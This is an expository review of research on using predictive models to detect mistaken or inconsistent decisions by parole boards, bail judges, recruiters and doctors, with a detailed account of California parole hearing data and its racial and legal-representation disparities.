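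In all these studies, the expert's decisions could be checked against something outside the expert's opinion, such as a diagnosis, a later rating or a defendant's conduct after release. The results give some reason to expect that departures from a court's usual practice are often mistakes, but they can't confirm it for questions such as whether a workplace was hostile, where no outside check exists.

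### A hiring experiment

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that noise in past decisions can be useful as well as a nuisance, because inconsistent decision-makers sometimes give a chance to people they would normally reject. Their records then contain evidence that consistent decision-makers would never have produced.

Suppose a recruiter repeatedly has to choose which of two applicants to interview, one from a famous college and one from an obscure college. Applicants from obscure colleges pass the interview 60 per cent of the time and applicants from famous ones 30 per cent, but the recruiter prefers famous colleges. The company records only who received a job offer, so an applicant who was never interviewed looks the same as one who failed. An engineer trains a model on these records and has it always pick the type of applicant with more offers.

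Suppose a recruiter picks one applicant from each pair, and 60 per cent of those picked from obscure colleges earn offers, compared with 30 per cent from famous ones. If the recruiter always picks the famous college, applicants from obscure colleges have no offers, and the model copies the bias perfectly. If random moods lead the recruiter to pick the obscure college 20 per cent of the time, 100 pairs produce 12 offers for obscure colleges and 24 for famous ones. The model therefore always picks the famous college and gets 30 offers, fewer than the recruiter's 36, because it drops the recruiter's occasional picks from obscure colleges, which did better. If the recruiter picks the obscure college 40 per cent of the time, obscure colleges earn 24 offers and famous ones 18. The model then always picks the obscure college and gets 60 offers, compared with the recruiter's 42.

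In this example, the model overcomes the bias once the recruiter picks the better type more than a third of the time. Cowgill shows that less noise is needed when the difference in quality is larger. If the pass rates were 90 and 10 per cent, picking the better type about one time in ten would be enough. Some bias remains even after the model starts to favour the better type, because 24 offers to 18 understates its true two-to-one advantage. The bias would disappear only if the recruiter had picked at random.

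Cowgill tested a model of this sort at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company trained it on four years of applications to predict who would receive an offer. It then scored about 40,000 new applicants and picked out roughly 800 with at least a 10 per cent chance. A random half of these got an interview automatically, while the rest went through the usual human screening. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment. Applicants whom the model picked but the screeners would have rejected were 14 per cent more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than those whom both picked. They were also 18 per cent more likely to accept. Once hired, they were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, based on a crude measure, the lines of code they added and deleted.

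The experiment is good evidence that a model trained on a company's flawed records can choose applicants better than the company's screeners can. The evidence that noise was the reason is weaker. Cowgill reports that the gains came from unconventional applicants whom the screeners had treated inconsistently, but the section on the role of noise is empty in the March 2020 draft.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to a parole board, because Cowgill's label was partly an outcome: it combined the decision to interview with how the interview went. A model trained only on the recruiter's choices would still have favoured the famous college when the recruiter chose the obscure one 40 per cent of the time. Similarly, a model trained only on whether the board granted parole can correct a commissioner who departs from the majority, but more noise in the decisions won't help it detect when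 the majority was wrong.

### Looking at a case's nearest neighbours

Bell and colleagues describe a more direct way to find anomalies. Their tool takes one candidate, finds the past candidates most like him, called his *nearest neighbours*, and checks whether the board treated him the same way it treated them.

An early version, built from 426 hearings of people who were young at the time of their crime, shows this as a map. A user enters facts about an imaginary candidate, such as a conviction for second-degree murder and 14 years served. The candidate appears as an icon surrounded by circles, each representing a real hearing, with the most similar hearings closest. Green circles are grants and red circles are refusals. A larger red circle means a longer wait until the next hearing. Dotted rings show which hearings would count as similar under stricter or looser definitions.

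Bell and colleagues imagine a group of candidates who have served over 25 years, completed more than 15 rehabilitation programmes and had no write-ups in the last five years. If the board grants parole to 90 per cent of them, the tool would flag the other 10 per cent for a second look. In Laqueur and Copus's terms, the flagged cases are type X cases that were decided wrongly, with a degree of error of 0.9.

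An advantage of this method is that the reviewer gets the neighbours' transcripts as well as a number, so he can judge for himself whether the neighbours resemble the candidate.

Resemblance is hard to measure. Someone has to decide whether a difference of three years served matters as much as a difference of three programmes completed, and that decision changes which candidates count as neighbours. Exact matches also become rare as more facts are compared. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow more than a million combinations, far more than the number of hearings Bell and colleagues have. A strict definition of a neighbour may therefore leave a candidate with only two or three, too few to show a pattern, while a loose one gives him many who differ from him in ways that might justify a different decision.

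Their project also includes a tool that searches transcripts for wording that is strange in its context, rather than looking for anomalous results. It found a hearing in which a commissioner called the candidate a "smart ass". Such a tool could lead a reviewer to an unfair hearing even if the decision itself looked normal, though someone who knows parole hearings has to separate the interesting finds from the irrelevant ones.

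### When the data leave something out

If the board released 90 of 100 candidates who fit Bell and colleagues' description, the ten it refused may have had unusually harsh commissioners. Or each of the ten may have told the commissioner that he planned to track down a witness who had testified against him, which the data omit because nobody thought to extract threats from the transcripts. The data are identical in both situations, and so is the degree of error, 0.9 for each refusal. But a reviewer who read the transcripts would want to reverse all ten refusals in the first situation and none in the second.

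*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, divides what influences a judge into recorded facts, facts that only the judge can observe, and noise. A decision model has only the recorded facts. When a ruling differs from the model's prediction, the difference may come from noise or from something relevant that the judge observed, and the model can't separate the two.

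People may also disagree about what counts as a fact and what counts as noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count an expression of remorse as a fact that only the judge observes, and demeanour as noise. But in a parole hearing, the commissioner judges remorse partly from demeanour. If a man describes his crime in a flat voice, one commissioner may hear indifference and another nerves.

This also affects whether the degree of error can be read as the share of judges who would disagree. In the second situation, the model estimates that 90 per cent of judges would disagree with each refusal, but if they had all heard the threat, perhaps none would. The 90 per cent describes how judges ruled on other people who look the same in the data. Type Z has the same problem, because a predicted probability of 0.5 may mean either that judges are split on every such case or that an unrecorded fact makes half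 the cases clear wins and half clear losses.

Laqueur and Copus prefer machine learning partly because missing information weakened the older bootstrapping models. Machine learning can search many facts for combinations that predict the ruling, and some of these combinations may stand in for what the judge observed. For example, a man who threatens witnesses may also have a record of threatening other prisoners. But no method can recover a threat that left no trace in the data.

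Errors in the data can also produce false flags. Bell and colleagues mention the possibility that someone records 55 completed programmes instead of 5. The candidate's record would then look extraordinary, and the decision to refuse him would look clearly wrong.

A model can miss a decision that deserves a second reading if its facts come from the person who made the decision. Bell and colleagues found a case in which a commissioner refused parole and said the candidate was contesting part of his offence. At a later hearing, another commissioner granted parole and said he was not contesting it, though the candidate's account had not changed. If "contests the offence" went into the data as a fact about the first hearing, the refusal might look normal, and the model would miss it. This is one reason Bell and colleagues extract facts from the transcript instead of asking commissioners to fill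 in a form.

Bell and colleagues therefore say that an anomaly shows only that a decision is worth a "second look". A reviewer who reads the transcript may find that the commissioner was right to treat the case as an exception, which a system of individual hearings is meant to allow.

Reviewing flagged refusals is worthwhile even when most of the flags are false. A typical transcript is 100 to 150 pages long, so if only one flagged refusal in ten were a real mistake, a reviewer would read 1,000 to 1,500 pages to find it. But a candidate refused parole waits at least three years for another hearing.

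However, reviewers have to judge the files independently of the model. In Cowgill's experiment, human screeners who knew that the model had recommended an applicant agreed with it 85 per cent of the time, excluding applicants who had withdrawn. Screeners who judged similar applicants without knowing this agreed only 60 per cent of the time. Reviewers who know that a model has flagged a refusal might be just as inclined to agree with it. A board could guard against this by mixing flagged files with randomly chosen ones and not telling reviewers which are which.

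## Can predicted outcomes show which past decisions were mistaken?

A decision model misses the mistakes that nearly every commissioner makes. To find them, a reviewer needs a standard of correctness from outside the board, and the obvious one is what happened after the decision. Suppose a board refuses nine in ten older men who committed a murder decades ago, and the one in ten it releases almost never commit another crime. The refusals then start to look wrong, even though they are correct when judged by colleagues' practice.

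Economists have used this idea to look for racial bias that judges share. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, describe a study of bail by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, who focused on borderline defendants, those whose cases a judge might easily have decided the other way. If judges applied one standard to everyone, borderline Black and white defendants should have similar rearrest rates after release. The rate was lower for Black defendants, which suggests that judges held them to a stricter standard for release.

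A bad outcome doesn't by itself make a decision mistaken. If a board releases 100 people who each have a 5 per cent chance of rearrest, police will rearrest about five of them, but the board may still have been right to release all 100. The reviewer has to judge each decision by the risk the board could have seen at the time, and needs an outcome model to estimate that risk. Reviewing past decisions this way therefore still requires forecasting. When the board refused release, the reviewer depends entirely on the forecast, because he has to estimate what the person would have done if released.

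### Outcomes that nobody saw

Suppose 100 candidates have identical records on paper. The board releases 40 of them, and police rearrest four within three years. An outcome model trained on these records gives all 100 a 10 per cent risk of rearrest, including the 60 whom the board refused. A reviewer might conclude that the board is needlessly keeping 60 low-risk men in prison.

But suppose the commissioners learned at the hearings that 30 of the men had nowhere to live, a fact missing from the data, and refused all 30. If police would have rearrested 12 of these men, and three of the other 30 refused men, the true rate among the refused is 15 out of 60, or 25 per cent. The records would look the same whether that rate was 10 or 25 per cent, and no number of further hearings of the same kind would show which is correct.

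This is the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, says it arises because the data "were collected under the very decision system we seek to improve".

Hidden information of this kind affects real decisions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined judges' justifications in bail cases in Harris County, Texas, where defendants with similar recorded features got different decisions. Some of the differences came from mistakes on the court's forms. Others came from crimes committed outside the county, which the database didn't cover, or from details that the judge heard at the hearing. One judge granted a personal bond (release without paying bail) partly because the defendant had been in custody in another jurisdiction, a fact that a model could not have learned from the court data.

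### Checking strict judges against lenient ones

Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way around the problem in their study of bail in New York City. Arrested people there go before whichever judge is sitting, so cases within a given courtroom and shift are assigned almost at random. The most lenient fifth of judges had a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. The lenient judges must therefore have released many people whom the strict judges would have jailed, and the records show what those people did next.

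Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge are each randomly assigned 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them fail to appear in court. The strict judge releases 70, and 12 fail to appear. By jailing 20 more people, the strict judge prevents about six failures to appear. A model then ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by predicted risk. We know how the riskiest 20 behaved because the lenient judge released them. If ten of them failed to appear, jailing those 20 would have prevented ten failures instead of about six, so the strict judge was jailing some of the wrong people.

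Researchers call this method contraction, and it cannot assess the ten people whom even the lenient judge jailed. Laqueur and Copus point out that this limitation matters more for parole than for bail. If the most lenient commissioner on a board releases 40 per cent of candidates, the method cannot assess the other 60 per cent.

Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a citywide policy that released people in order of predicted risk. It reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York's judges were supposed to consider. The simulation assumed that people whom the judges had jailed would have behaved like released people with similar recorded facts. These two estimates are therefore more vulnerable to the selective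 labels problem than the comparison between lenient and strict judges.

Ribers and Ullrich (2020), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, note that this comparison is valid only if judges are equally good at recognising risk and differ only in how much of it they will accept. Suppose the lenient judge in the example is unusually good at spotting the ten people most likely to abscond. The 90 she releases are then safer than the 90 an ordinary judge would have released, and her skill is wrongly credited to the model.

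### What was the judge trying to do?

A judge who jails someone with a low predicted risk may have seen something in court that the data don't record, or she may care about something other than failures to appear. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) proves that without further assumptions, no pattern of decisions can show that she predicts badly. If every recorded fact might affect what she wants to achieve, or if jailed defendants might have behaved in any way had they been released, any set of choices is consistent with accurate predictions.

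Rambachan makes a test possible by restricting what can be assumed about the judge's aims and about how jailed defendants would have behaved. The researcher has to name the facts that may affect the judge's aims, such as race or age. All other facts, such as a history of missing court dates, may influence her only by changing her estimate of the risk. A judge who is prejudiced, or merciful to the young, can therefore pass the test, because it detects only bad predictions. The researcher then uses random assignment to set a limit on how badly the jailed defendants could have behaved.

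Suppose a strict judge sees two groups of 100 defendants, all of the same race and age. In the first group, where predicted risk is low, she releases 70 people and seven fail to appear. Lenient judges release 90 out of every 100 such people, and nine fail to appear. The ten they jail might all have failed to appear too, so the total for the group could be at most 19. Seven of those are people the strict judge released, so at most 12 of the 30 she jailed, or 40 per cent, would have failed to appear. In the second group, where predicted risk is high, she releases 50 people and 25 of them, or 50 per cent, fail to appear.

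This judge can't be both predicting risk accurately and jailing exactly the people whose risk is above some limit. If she were, everyone she released would be less risky than everyone she jailed, so no group she released could do worse on average than a group she jailed. This holds whatever she learned in the courtroom, as long as she used it only to judge risk.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in the city between November 2008 and November 2013, each of whom heard at least 5,000. The often-quoted result is that at least 20 per cent of the judges, or five of the 25, make systematic prediction mistakes. This result assumes that race and age may affect a judge's aims. If race and the seriousness of the charge may affect them instead, the figure is 32 per cent,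 or eight judges. Both figures are corrected for the false alarms that come from running many tests at once. Without the correction, about half of the judges fail the test.

The choice of outcome matters even more. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted rearrests together with failures to appear, at least 64 per cent of the judges failed the test. When they allowed for judges weighing failures to appear, violent crimes and other crimes separately, the figure fell back to at least 20 per cent. Many judges who look mistaken under a combined measure may simply care more about some of its parts than others.

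The judges who failed the test treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. Their clearest mistakes involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk, and most of these defendants were Black. Every judge passed the test for defendants in the middle of the range. So this method, like Laqueur and Copus's ranking of unusual rulings, works best on cases that should have been easy and is little help with close ones. New York changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so the results may not apply to its courts today.

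A judge can fail the test even if she predicted the risk correctly. Suppose she learns in court that a defendant is the only carer for two small children. This might make him more likely to miss a court date, since he has to find a babysitter, but it also makes jailing him more harmful. She releases him knowing the risk. The children aren't recorded in the data, so if she sees many such defendants, her decisions may look like prediction mistakes. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge this problem, giving unrecorded family circumstances as an example, and describe their result as a joint test of the judges' predictions and of the assumption about the judges' aims.

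Later researchers have looked for questions they can answer with less guesswork. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) returns to the New York judges and considers a quota requiring the strictest 90 per cent to match the release rate of the most lenient 10 per cent. The judges would still choose whom to release, so researchers don't have to assume that a model would make a better decision in a particular case. D'Amour welcomes new statistical methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which replace some of the rules of thumb researchers had used to evaluate systems under selective labels.

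Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90 per cent of them performed worse than the algorithm. The extra information these judges got in the courtroom usually didn't make up for their mistakes. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the results of the wider research comparing judges with algorithms as mixed. Experiments give people and models the same facts but leave out much of what a real judge would see, while studies of real courts have to deal with the missing outcomes.

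### The New York parole board

*An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* estimates the risk of men whom the New York parole board refused to release. Laqueur and Copus trained outcome models on 4,168 men released between 2012 and 2015, using 91 facts about each, and then applied the models to the men who were refused. The released and refused men had quite similar predicted risks. The board was refusing many low-risk men and releasing many high-risk ones. The data don't identify who heard each case, so Laqueur and Copus couldn't compare lenient and strict commissioners.

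They estimate that if the board had released everyone who came before it, 35 per cent would have been arrested within three years. The actual rate among those it released was 31 per cent. By this estimate, refusing about four-fifths of candidates lowered the arrest rate of those released by only four percentage points.

Laqueur and Copus then asked what the board could have achieved in 2015 by releasing the men with the lowest predicted risk. Because the refused men might be more dangerous than their records suggest, they repeated the calculation assuming that these men's true risk was twice the prediction.

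| | What the board did | Release by risk, if predictions are right | Release by risk, if refused men are twice as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any arrest within three years, same number released | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Violent felony arrest within three years, same number released | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| Share of candidates released, arrest rates no higher | 20% | 80% | 49% |

Even in the last column, the board could have more than doubled its releases without raising the arrest rate. It could also have released Black, Hispanic and white men at equal rates with almost no reduction in the total.

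All of this depends on "twice as risky" being a cautious enough assumption, so Laqueur and Copus checked it in three ways. The first check used 3,642 men who had a second hearing after being refused parole. If the commissioners had noticed something damning that was missing from the data, and it was still present at the second hearing, these men should have done worse than a decision model predicted. The model's average predicted chance of parole for them at the first hearing was 20 per cent, and 24 per cent were granted it at the second. This is weak evidence about how dangerous the men were, because the second hearing usually came two years later, when they may have changed, and because it shows what the board thought of them rather than what they did.

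A better check comes from 6,784 men whom the board refused but who left prison when their sentences ended. Their behaviour after release supplies the outcome that is normally missing. The model predicted their overall arrest rate accurately, but 11.7 per cent were arrested for a violent felony, compared with a predicted 9 per cent. The actual rate was therefore 30 per cent higher than predicted, well short of double. The men were typically released nine months after their last hearing, which was probably too soon for them to have become much safer.

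This check can't cover men serving life, because their sentences never run out. They include most of the men convicted of murder, whose parole is most disputed. The California board mainly hears people with life sentences, so the check would be of limited use to a reviewer there. Another problem is that men on parole report to an officer, while men who have served their whole sentence generally don't, and this could affect how often police arrest them.

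The third check does include men serving life. In 2017, after critical press coverage and the appointment of new commissioners, the board's release rate rose from about 20 to 31 per cent. The candidates' recorded characteristics had barely changed, so many of the men released that year would probably have stayed in prison under the old board. The model predicted that 15 per cent of those released would be arrested within a year, and 17.6 per cent were. If the additional men account for the whole difference, their arrest rate was about 50 per cent higher than predicted. Their rate of arrest for violent crimes matched the prediction.

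The three checks are good evidence that the refused men were not, as a group, twice as dangerous as they looked, but they don't show why the board refused them. Under New York law, the board can refuse a man if his release would "so deprecate the seriousness of his crime as to undermine respect for law". A commissioner who believes a murderer is harmless may therefore lawfully keep him in prison because 15 years seems too short for a killing.

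Some evidence suggests this was happening. Among men released after a second-degree murder conviction, about 1 per cent were later arrested for a violent felony, compared with almost 12 per cent of those convicted of third-degree burglary. A board that cared only about risk would have released nearly all of the first group before most of the second. The actual board paroled each group only slightly more often than other candidates. Laqueur and Copus think the commissioners may have wanted retribution, or feared the headlines if a released murderer killed again. They add that the board may simply be bad at assessing risk, and their data can't show which explanation is right.

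They therefore describe their study as an evaluation of the law as well as the board. That seems right, but it changes what "mistaken" means. A refusal classed as a mistake under their model is one that departs from releasing people according to risk, which can be legal in New York. The outcome standard fits California's law better, since the board there may refuse only candidates who pose an unreasonable risk to public safety.

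### Doctors, tests and knees

Some medical cases are clearer, because most people agree on what a diagnosis is for. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. The labels are selective here too, since only tested patients have a test result. Many of the tested patients had a low predicted risk and did not benefit from the test. For untested patients, the study used what happened to them later, and many with a high predicted risk went on to have serious heart problems or die. Ribers and Ullrich point out that this kind of evidence is limited because a patient who never returns to the hospital counts as recovered.

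Fear of lawsuits would lead doctors to test too many people, and pressure to save money would lead them to test too few, but neither aim explains why they would test low-risk patients while sending high-risk ones home. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that the doctors were misjudging risk, partly by giving too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. Because doctors learn to look for the same typical symptoms, a decision model would probably have copied this error.

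Ribers and Ullrich found a setting in which the outcome doesn't depend on the decision. When a Danish family doctor suspects a urinary tract infection, she can send a urine sample to a laboratory, but the result takes several days and the patient needs treatment now. She has to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics before she knows if there are any bacteria. The result arrives later whether or not she prescribed them, so researchers don't have to guess what it would have been had she decided differently. Some selection remains because doctors choose whose urine to send, but Ribers and Ullrich found little sign that this distorted their results.

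Moving prescriptions from low-risk to high-risk patients would have reduced antibiotic use by an estimated 10 per cent without leaving more infections untreated. Prescriptions for patients with no bacterial infection would also have fallen by 25 per cent. More than a third of the doctors seemed not to use the information in their patients' records, such as past infections.

Even here, a doctor who prescribes more than the model would may be less worried about antibiotic resistance rather than worse at diagnosis. Every course of antibiotics helps bacteria become resistant, which harms other people later, and doctors weigh that harm differently. Ribers and Ullrich estimate that the average doctor weighs the harm to others from one prescription at slightly more than half the benefit of curing one patient. They estimate this weight separately from diagnostic skill, so they can distinguish a doctor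 who misses infections from one who worries more about resistance.

The heart attack and antibiotics studies used models to check decisions. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) used a model to check the measurement doctors base their decisions on. Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee report more pain than white patients whose X-rays have the same severity grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or the grading system might miss something in the knee.

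A model trained to reproduce radiologists' grades could not separate these explanations, because it would learn to detect only the signs that radiologists already grade. Pierson and colleagues instead trained a model on the same kind of X-ray to predict the pain that patients reported. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9 per cent of the racial gap in pain, while the new model's scores accounted for 43 per cent. Much of the unexplained pain therefore had visible signs in the knee that the standard grades leave out. Doctors use these grades when they decide who gets a knee replacement, so the missing signs matter for treatment.

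The result is probably the clearest example of a model revealing something that a whole profession overlooks, and the model did so because the researchers changed the label it was trained to predict. The result doesn't show that the features the model detected cause the pain, or that surgery would relieve it.

### Arrests are not crimes

A poor choice of label can do the opposite. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) use the term "target variable bias" for systematic differences between the outcome experts care about and the one in the data. For example, a parole board cares about crime, but the data record arrests.

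Suppose one in five men released to each of two neighbourhoods commits a burglary, and police catch half of the burglars in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. An outcome model trained on arrests will then estimate a risk of 10 per cent for men from the first and 5 per cent for men from the second. A reviewer who relies on it will underestimate the risk for both groups. He will also conclude that more refusals of release were mistaken in the second group, although both groups are equally dangerous.

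Laqueur and Copus reduce this problem by looking separately at arrests for violent felonies, where police have less discretion than with drug possession. They cite surveys of crime victims suggesting that racial gaps in arrests for violence mostly reflect who committed the crimes. They also include race in the model, though the law bars the board from considering it. If police arrest Black men more readily, a long arrest record is weaker evidence of risk for a Black man than for a white man, and a model can adjust for this only if it includes race. Their estimates barely changed when they left race out.

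*A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* uses convictions instead of arrests, so that a wrongful arrest doesn't count as a new crime. The paper acknowledges that this misses crimes that go undetected or never lead to a conviction. It also states that everyone counted as reoffending almost certainly did commit another crime. That would be too optimistic in the United States, where Ludwig and Mullainathan report that 90 to 95 per cent of convictions come from plea bargains, and some innocent people plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence.

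Earlier decisions can also change the outcomes used to judge them. Suppose a parole board refuses to release a man who has a job and a flat waiting for him. Two years later he leaves prison with neither, and police arrest him for theft. His arrest makes the refusal look wise in the data, though the refusal may have helped to cause it. Laqueur and Copus looked for such an effect among the men who had served their full sentences. Each extra year between the last hearing and release was associated with a 5 per cent increase in the overall arrest rate, but they found no link with arrests for violent offences. This doesn't support the idea that the additional time made the men safer, though it doesn't prove that prison made them worse.

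The problem of unmeasured aims is harder to fix with better data about defendants, because the missing information is about the decision-maker. Asking decision-makers to record their predictions might help. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study in which Gottfredson had judges in Essex County, New Jersey, record in 1977 and 1978 how likely they thought each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between their predictions and what the defendants had done was only about 0.2. A judge who sentences mainly for retribution can still estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, so her other aims can't explain this result. If parole commissioners recorded a similar estimate at every hearing, a reviewer could tell whether a low-risk man stayed in prison because the commissioner misjudged his risk or because she thought he deserved to stay.

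## What have reviews of past decisions found, and did anyone act on them?

Laqueur and Copus had a table of 91 facts about each man released by the New York board. California publishes hearing transcripts but no such table, so Hong's team had to turn 35,105 transcripts into data before they could study what influenced the California board. Laqueur and Venancio, in *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings*, had already run a text-processing program over more than 8,000 hearings from 2011 to 2014. Project Recon covers about four times as many.

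### From transcripts to a table

Ten paid research assistants read the transcripts of 688 parole hearings. They started with a list of 118 facts to record, which legal scholars, former parole candidates, the governor's office and the parole board had helped to draw up. The team dropped many of these because readers couldn't agree on the answer or because nearly every candidate had the same one, which left 55 facts about each hearing. At forty minutes a transcript, one person would have needed about twelve working years to read the full collection, not just these 688.

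The team wrote programs to extract the rest. The date, the prison and the commissioner's name were easy to find because they appear on the title page. Other facts come up somewhere in a conversation of about 20,000 words, and experts wrote rules of thumb for finding many of them. One rule for finding first-degree murder convictions checks whether the words "first degree" occur in the first ten turns. No single rule is reliable, so a program learned from labelled transcripts how much weight to give each one.

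The rules worked well for some facts and badly for others. On the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.87 for whether a candidate had taken a course about gangs, 0.51 for the psychologist's risk rating and 0.41 for education. The low score for the risk rating puzzled the project's lawyers, since the rating is some combination of "low", "moderate" and "high". But the discussion of risk in a hearing can be several thousand words long, and Hong suspects that it also uses those three words with other meanings.

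The team then used hand-written rules to cut each transcript down to a few passages likely to contain the answer, and gave only those passages to a language model. Scores for four of the hardest facts (the risk rating, education, job offers and the date of the last disciplinary write-up) rose to between 0.83 and 0.89.

Hong thinks a score of 0.80 to 0.85 is good enough for studying the system as a whole, but that flagging individual cases probably requires a higher one. One misread date hardly changes an average over 35,000 hearings, but it can cause a case to be flagged wrongly.

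### Three regressions

Hong used the data to fit three versions of a logistic regression, a decision model in which each fact multiplies the *odds* of parole by a set amount. A candidate with a 20 per cent chance of parole has odds of 1 to 4. Doubling those odds to 1 to 2 raises the chance to 33 per cent, not 40.

One version uses only what the assistants read. Another uses only title pages and records from the prison department, and the last adds the facts that the programs extracted. The table gives the main results, with asterisks marking multipliers that are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

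| | Human readers | Official records | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 688 | 34,993 | 34,993 |
| AUC | 0.804 | 0.730 | 0.822 |
| Privately hired lawyer | 1.71* | 2.48 | 2.11 |
| Commissioner's past grant rate 10 points higher | 1.74 | 1.34 | 1.41 |
| Risk rating one step higher | 0.49 | not available | 0.48 |
| Black rather than white | 0.83* | 0.95* | 0.95* |
| Latinx rather than white | 0.64* | 1.14 | 0.91 |

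AUC measures how well a model separates grants from refusals. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen grant a higher score than a randomly chosen refusal, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Hong measured it on hearings left out of the training data.

Adding the facts extracted from the transcripts raises the AUC from 0.730 to 0.822 on the same set of hearings. The version based on human readers does nearly as well with a fiftieth of the hearings, because the readers recorded more about each one. But when a grant is paired with a refusal, even the best version ranks the refusal higher almost one time in five. Some of those pairs will involve arbitrary decisions, and others will involve something missing from the data.

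### The luck of the draw

Commissioners differ widely in how often they grant parole. At the 10th percentile, a commissioner had granted it in 4.76 per cent of past hearings, compared with 34.37 per cent at the 90th. Part of this gap arises because the board became more generous between 2007 and 2019, and because commissioners who sit at high-security prisons see harder cases. Hong reports that, after controlling for the recorded facts, having the more lenient commissioner multiplies a candidate's odds of parole by 2.8. Someone with a 10 per cent chance before the strict commissioner would have about a 24 per cent chance before the lenient one.

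Hong also ran a test that depends less on the regression. She assumed that, within one prison in one year, hearings were assigned to commissioners by chance. She then used a computer to reshuffle the hearings among the commissioners 10,000 times, recording each commissioner's grant rate each time. Of the 52 commissioners with at least 50 hearings, 14 had actual grant rates outside the range that covered 99.9 per cent of their reshuffled rates. By chance alone, even one of the 52 would fall outside that range only about one time in twenty.

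This is the best evidence of noise in the California data. It relies only on the commissioner's name, the prison, the date and the result, so it would be valid even if the programs had misread everything else in the transcripts. It can't show whether the strict commissioners or the lenient ones were right.

Candidates also have no control over who else attends the hearing. The odds of parole are less than half as high when a victim or a victim's representative attends, and about 30 per cent lower when a district attorney does. Both almost always oppose release. Each additional year without a disciplinary write-up is associated with odds only 2 per cent higher. At that rate, a candidate would need more than thirty years of good behaviour to match the advantage associated with having a private lawyer.

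That comparison is probably unfair to the board. The date of the last write-up was hard to extract, and random errors in a fact tend to make its influence look smaller than it is. In the hearings that people read, where the definition is slightly different, each clean year is associated with 6 per cent higher odds, and about nine clean years would match the difference in odds associated with having the lawyer.

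Among the facts about the candidates themselves, the psychologist's risk rating predicts the decision best. Hong writes that candidates rated "high" are 19.4 times less likely to get parole than those rated "low". That figure is a ratio of odds, so a candidate with a 50 per cent chance of parole on a low rating would have about a 5 per cent chance on a high one, a tenfold difference. It also depends on the regression's assumption that each of the four steps from low to high cuts the odds by the same proportion, roughly half.

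Even so, the rating matters a great deal, although some of its apparent influence may come from evidence that both the psychologist and the board see.

### Who can hire a lawyer

California appoints a lawyer for parole candidates who can't afford one. Candidates who hired their own lawyer had about 2.1 times the odds of parole of those with an appointed one, after controlling for other factors. White candidates had a private lawyer in 27.2 per cent of their hearings, Latinx candidates in 18.3 per cent and Black candidates in 17.7 per cent. Women had one in 43.6 per cent of their hearings and men in 20.0 per cent.

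The transcripts give some idea of what clients get when they pay for a private lawyer. Private lawyers spoke nearly twice as many words as appointed ones, and their clients spoke about 25 per cent more than clients of appointed lawyers. Hong's team asked a legal expert who had not seen the data for terms that a competent parole lawyer might use, such as "objection" and the names of leading parole cases. Appointed lawyers used 14 of the 17 terms less often than private lawyers did. The words most typical of appointed lawyers included "uh", "um" and "inaudible", the transcriber's mark for speech that could not be made out.

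Better lawyers might get more people out, but candidates with private lawyers already have other advantages. For instance, those with a job waiting for them have about twice the odds of having hired a lawyer. Hong controls for job offers, but she can't control for housing, because the information was too patchy to use, or for lawyers turning down hopeless cases.

### Is the board biased against Black and Latinx candidates?

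The regression results on race are inconclusive. Latinx candidates have higher odds of parole than white candidates when the regression uses only the official records, but lower odds when it also includes the extracted facts. One passage in the dissertation gives the figure as 0.55 times as likely as white candidates to get parole, but the regression results give 0.91. The passage may have mistakenly used the figure for Latinx candidates' odds of hiring a lawyer, which is 0.55. None of the three versions of the regression finds a difference between Black and white candidates that is clearly more than chance.

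The estimated gap in parole odds between Black and white candidates depends heavily on how the regression controls for risk ratings. Black candidates tended to get higher ratings than white candidates with similar recorded facts. When Hong controlled for the full rating, Black candidates' odds of parole were about 5 per cent lower than white candidates', a difference that could be due to chance. When Hong controlled for only the part of each rating that ethnicity and the other recorded facts can't predict, Black candidates' odds were 16 per cent lower, and chance is not a plausible explanation.

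Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 5 per cent figure compares people who came to the hearing with the same rating, so it is more relevant to whether commissioners discriminate. The 16 per cent figure includes any disparity that arose in the psychologist's assessment, which makes it more relevant to whether Black prisoners get a fair chance at parole.

Hong says the analysis neither shows nor rules out that race, or any other variable in the regression, causes the board to grant or refuse parole. Disciplinary write-ups may themselves reflect racism among prison staff, in which case controlling for them hides part of the problem. The board may also be responding to something legitimate that differs between groups and that nobody extracted.

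### What can newer language models read?

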